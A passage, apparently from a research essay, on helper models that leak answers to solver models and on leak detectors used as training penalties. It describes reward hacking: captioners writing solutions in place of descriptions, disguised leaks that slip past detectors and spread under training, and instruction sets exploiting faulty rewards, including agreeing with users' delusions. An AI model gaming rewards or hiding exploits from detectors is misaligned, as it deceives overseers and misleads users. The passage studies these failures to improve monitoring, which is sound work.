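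The last rewrite in the first table shows the test's main weakness. It gives the solver the entire method and leaves only arithmetic, yet it leads to 300, just as the list of quantities does. If the item is meant to test reasoning with percentages, the helper has already done that reasoning. Placeholders don't prevent this, since a helper can write the same instructions with P1, P2 and F.

Changing the item's structure as well as its values wouldn't help. Suppose the second price change applies to the reduced price in the helper's version and to the old price in the solver's. A leaked method would lead the solver to a wrong answer, but so would an accurate explanation of what the second change applies to in the helper's version. Withholding information works only when solving requires something that clarifying doesn't. When the difficulty lies in choosing the method, solving and clarifying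 both depend on how the quantities relate. A tester would then have to rely on other evidence, such as whether the rewrite also helps a solver that reads well but can't choose the method.

Some tasks have no values to change. For example, a question about Mother Teresa's birthday has a fixed answer, and asking about someone else would require a different fact.

Where the test applies, a developer could use it for training by rewarding the helper when the solver succeeds on values the helper never saw. The helper would then get no reward for leaking a value such as 50 or 0.96, and the developer wouldn't need a detector to find the leak. However, the helper would still be rewarded for leaking a method.

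### Leak detectors as training penalties

An image captioner has to see the picture, but a developer can withhold the question. The captioner then can't aim the caption at the answer, though it may also leave out a detail that the question depends on. Gou and colleagues tested general and question-specific captions in a system where a captioner passes its text to a separate reasoning model. After training, the system averaged 51.1 percent with general captions and 53.2 percent with question-specific ones. In both cases the reasoning model also received the captioner's own attempt at a solution, so this comparison can't show how much the question-specific captions revealed about the answer.

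Developers who do show the captioner the question can penalise leaks instead. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing with You*, trained a single model to do both jobs. As captioner, it describes what matters in the picture for a given question. As solver, it answers from the caption, with the picture also in view after an early phase of training. The captioner's reward is

reward = (1 − leak) × share of the solver's answers that are correct,

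where leak is 1 if another model judges that the caption gives away the answer, and 0 otherwise. A caption that the checker flags earns nothing, however well the solver does. The checker sees only the question and the caption, so it has to recognise an answer without knowing the right one.

Training raised the average score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 42.5 to 49.6 percent on eight visual reasoning tests. Without the leak checker, the average was 48.7. Miao and colleagues conclude that suppressing leaks helps the captioner learn to extract evidence, but most of the difference comes from one test, WeMath, where removing the checker lowered the score from 50.3 to 44.2. On the other seven, the average loss was only 0.2 points, and two scores were higher. The paper reports no error rate for the checker, so it is unclear how many leaks it stopped.

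*Visionary-R1* (Xia, Zang and colleagues, 2025), a related system, has no such check. It rewards a caption when a text-only reader can answer the question from it. In the paper's printed example, the caption lists eight values from a table and leaves the model to count those below 0.50, which is fair help. But a caption that gave the count would earn the same reward.

Gou and colleagues chose a milder penalty. Without one, their captioner increasingly wrote solutions instead of descriptions. Since penalising any solution content had done more harm than good, their check asks only whether the text contains a caption:

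reward = 1 if the solver answers correctly, minus 0.1 if the text also contains no caption.

A bare solution that leads the solver to the right answer therefore still earns 0.9, far more than a valid caption that doesn't. The penalty matters mostly when either would lead to the right answer, because the caption then earns slightly more. This small advantage was enough to keep the share of valid captions above 95 percent for the first 150 steps of training, perhaps because the captioner's own solutions were often wrong.

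Gou and colleagues audited 400 texts from the trained captioner by hand. The check accepted 379 of the 381 valid captions, but also 5 of the 19 invalid ones. One of the five was labelled a description of the image at its start and end, but in between it derived the circumference of a circle as 25.12 cm. Gou and colleagues describe the check as highly accurate and consider such cases too rare to affect performance. That is reasonable for a product, but the check missed 26 percent of the invalid texts (95 percent confidence interval roughly 12 to 49 percent). The valid captions could also contain parts of a solution, so the audit doesn't measure leakage as a whole.

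Missed leaks matter more in training than in a one-off test because training makes whatever earns a high reward more common. Suppose a captioner produces three kinds of text, and the reward is the one that Miao and colleagues use:

| Text | Solver succeeds (%) | Detector flags it (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest caption | 60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Open leak | 95 | 95 | 0.05 |
| Disguised leak | 90 | 20 | 0.72 |

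At the start, 90 percent of the texts are honest captions, 9 percent are open leaks and 1 percent are disguised leaks. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 percent. The ratio of disguised leaks to honest captions then grows by a factor of 0.72/0.60 = 1.2 per round.

| | Start | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
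|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that leak (%) | 10.0 | 6.4 | 29.9 |
| Texts that the detector flags (%) | 8.8 | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| Leaks that the detector catches (%) | 88 | 20 | 20 |

After 10 rounds, the penalty seems to have worked, and fewer texts actually leak. After 20 rounds, three times as many texts leak as at the start, but the detector flags fewer of them. The detector removes the leaks it catches, while the kinds it misses become more common.

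A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. The developer should measure leakage with a method that wasn't used in the reward, such as a hand audit of texts from the trained helper. For questions with numerical values, a mismatched-values test would also work, since disguising a number doesn't make it fit the solver's values.

### Exploits that the text states openly

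Auditing trained helpers would be easy if they tended to describe their own tricks. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) found something close to this in a related setting. It used GEPA, a method in which one model repeatedly revises a second model's standing instructions and keeps the revisions that raise the reward. The second model's weights don't change.

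The rewards were deliberately faulty. In one setting, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the model earned its reward on those questions by giving that answer. In another, the model earned more reward by agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI. A judging model then checked whether the instructions stated the exploit, for example by telling the model to use the answer given in a question's metadata.

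Instructions that often led to an exploit usually described it in plain language. When Biddulph and Carroll instead trained the same model's weights with reinforcement learning on the same rewards, the model's written reasoning mentioned the exploits less consistently. They also had another model delete the passages about exploits from the instructions, which reduced the exploits and preserved some of the legitimate improvement.

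In most of these runs, the optimising model was explicitly asked to look for exploits, which probably made it more willing to write them down. Biddulph and Carroll report that even without this request, instructions were easier to monitor than reasoning. All the exploits were simple, though, and only one model followed the instructions. In rare cases, the instructions led to an exploit without stating it.

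This is somewhat encouraging for tests of rewriting, because a fixed solver can only use a leak it understands, and another reader then has a fair chance of understanding it too. The argument is weaker for Miao and colleagues' system, where one model both writes and reads the captions and training changes both roles together. The model could develop conventions that another reader would miss. Giving the captions to a different solver would show whether it has.

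But a reader can understand a leak without recognising it as one. Instructions that apply to thousands of tasks have to state an exploit as a general strategy, which a person can spot in a single reading. A rewrite applies to only one task. If it says that two changes multiply a price by 0.96, the statement is clear, but it looks like part of the question to anyone who hasn't compared the rewrite with the original. Biddulph and Carroll also didn't penalise instructions for stating an exploit. If a helper loses reward whenever a detector finds a leak, training favours wording that the detector misses.

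Developers could apply the finding more directly by optimising a helper's instructions instead of its weights. If the optimiser adds "include the final answer in the rewrite", they can read that line and delete it. But a helper whose instructions never mention copying the answer could still leak it by accident, as the prompt writer did, and developers could detect this only by checking the rewrites.
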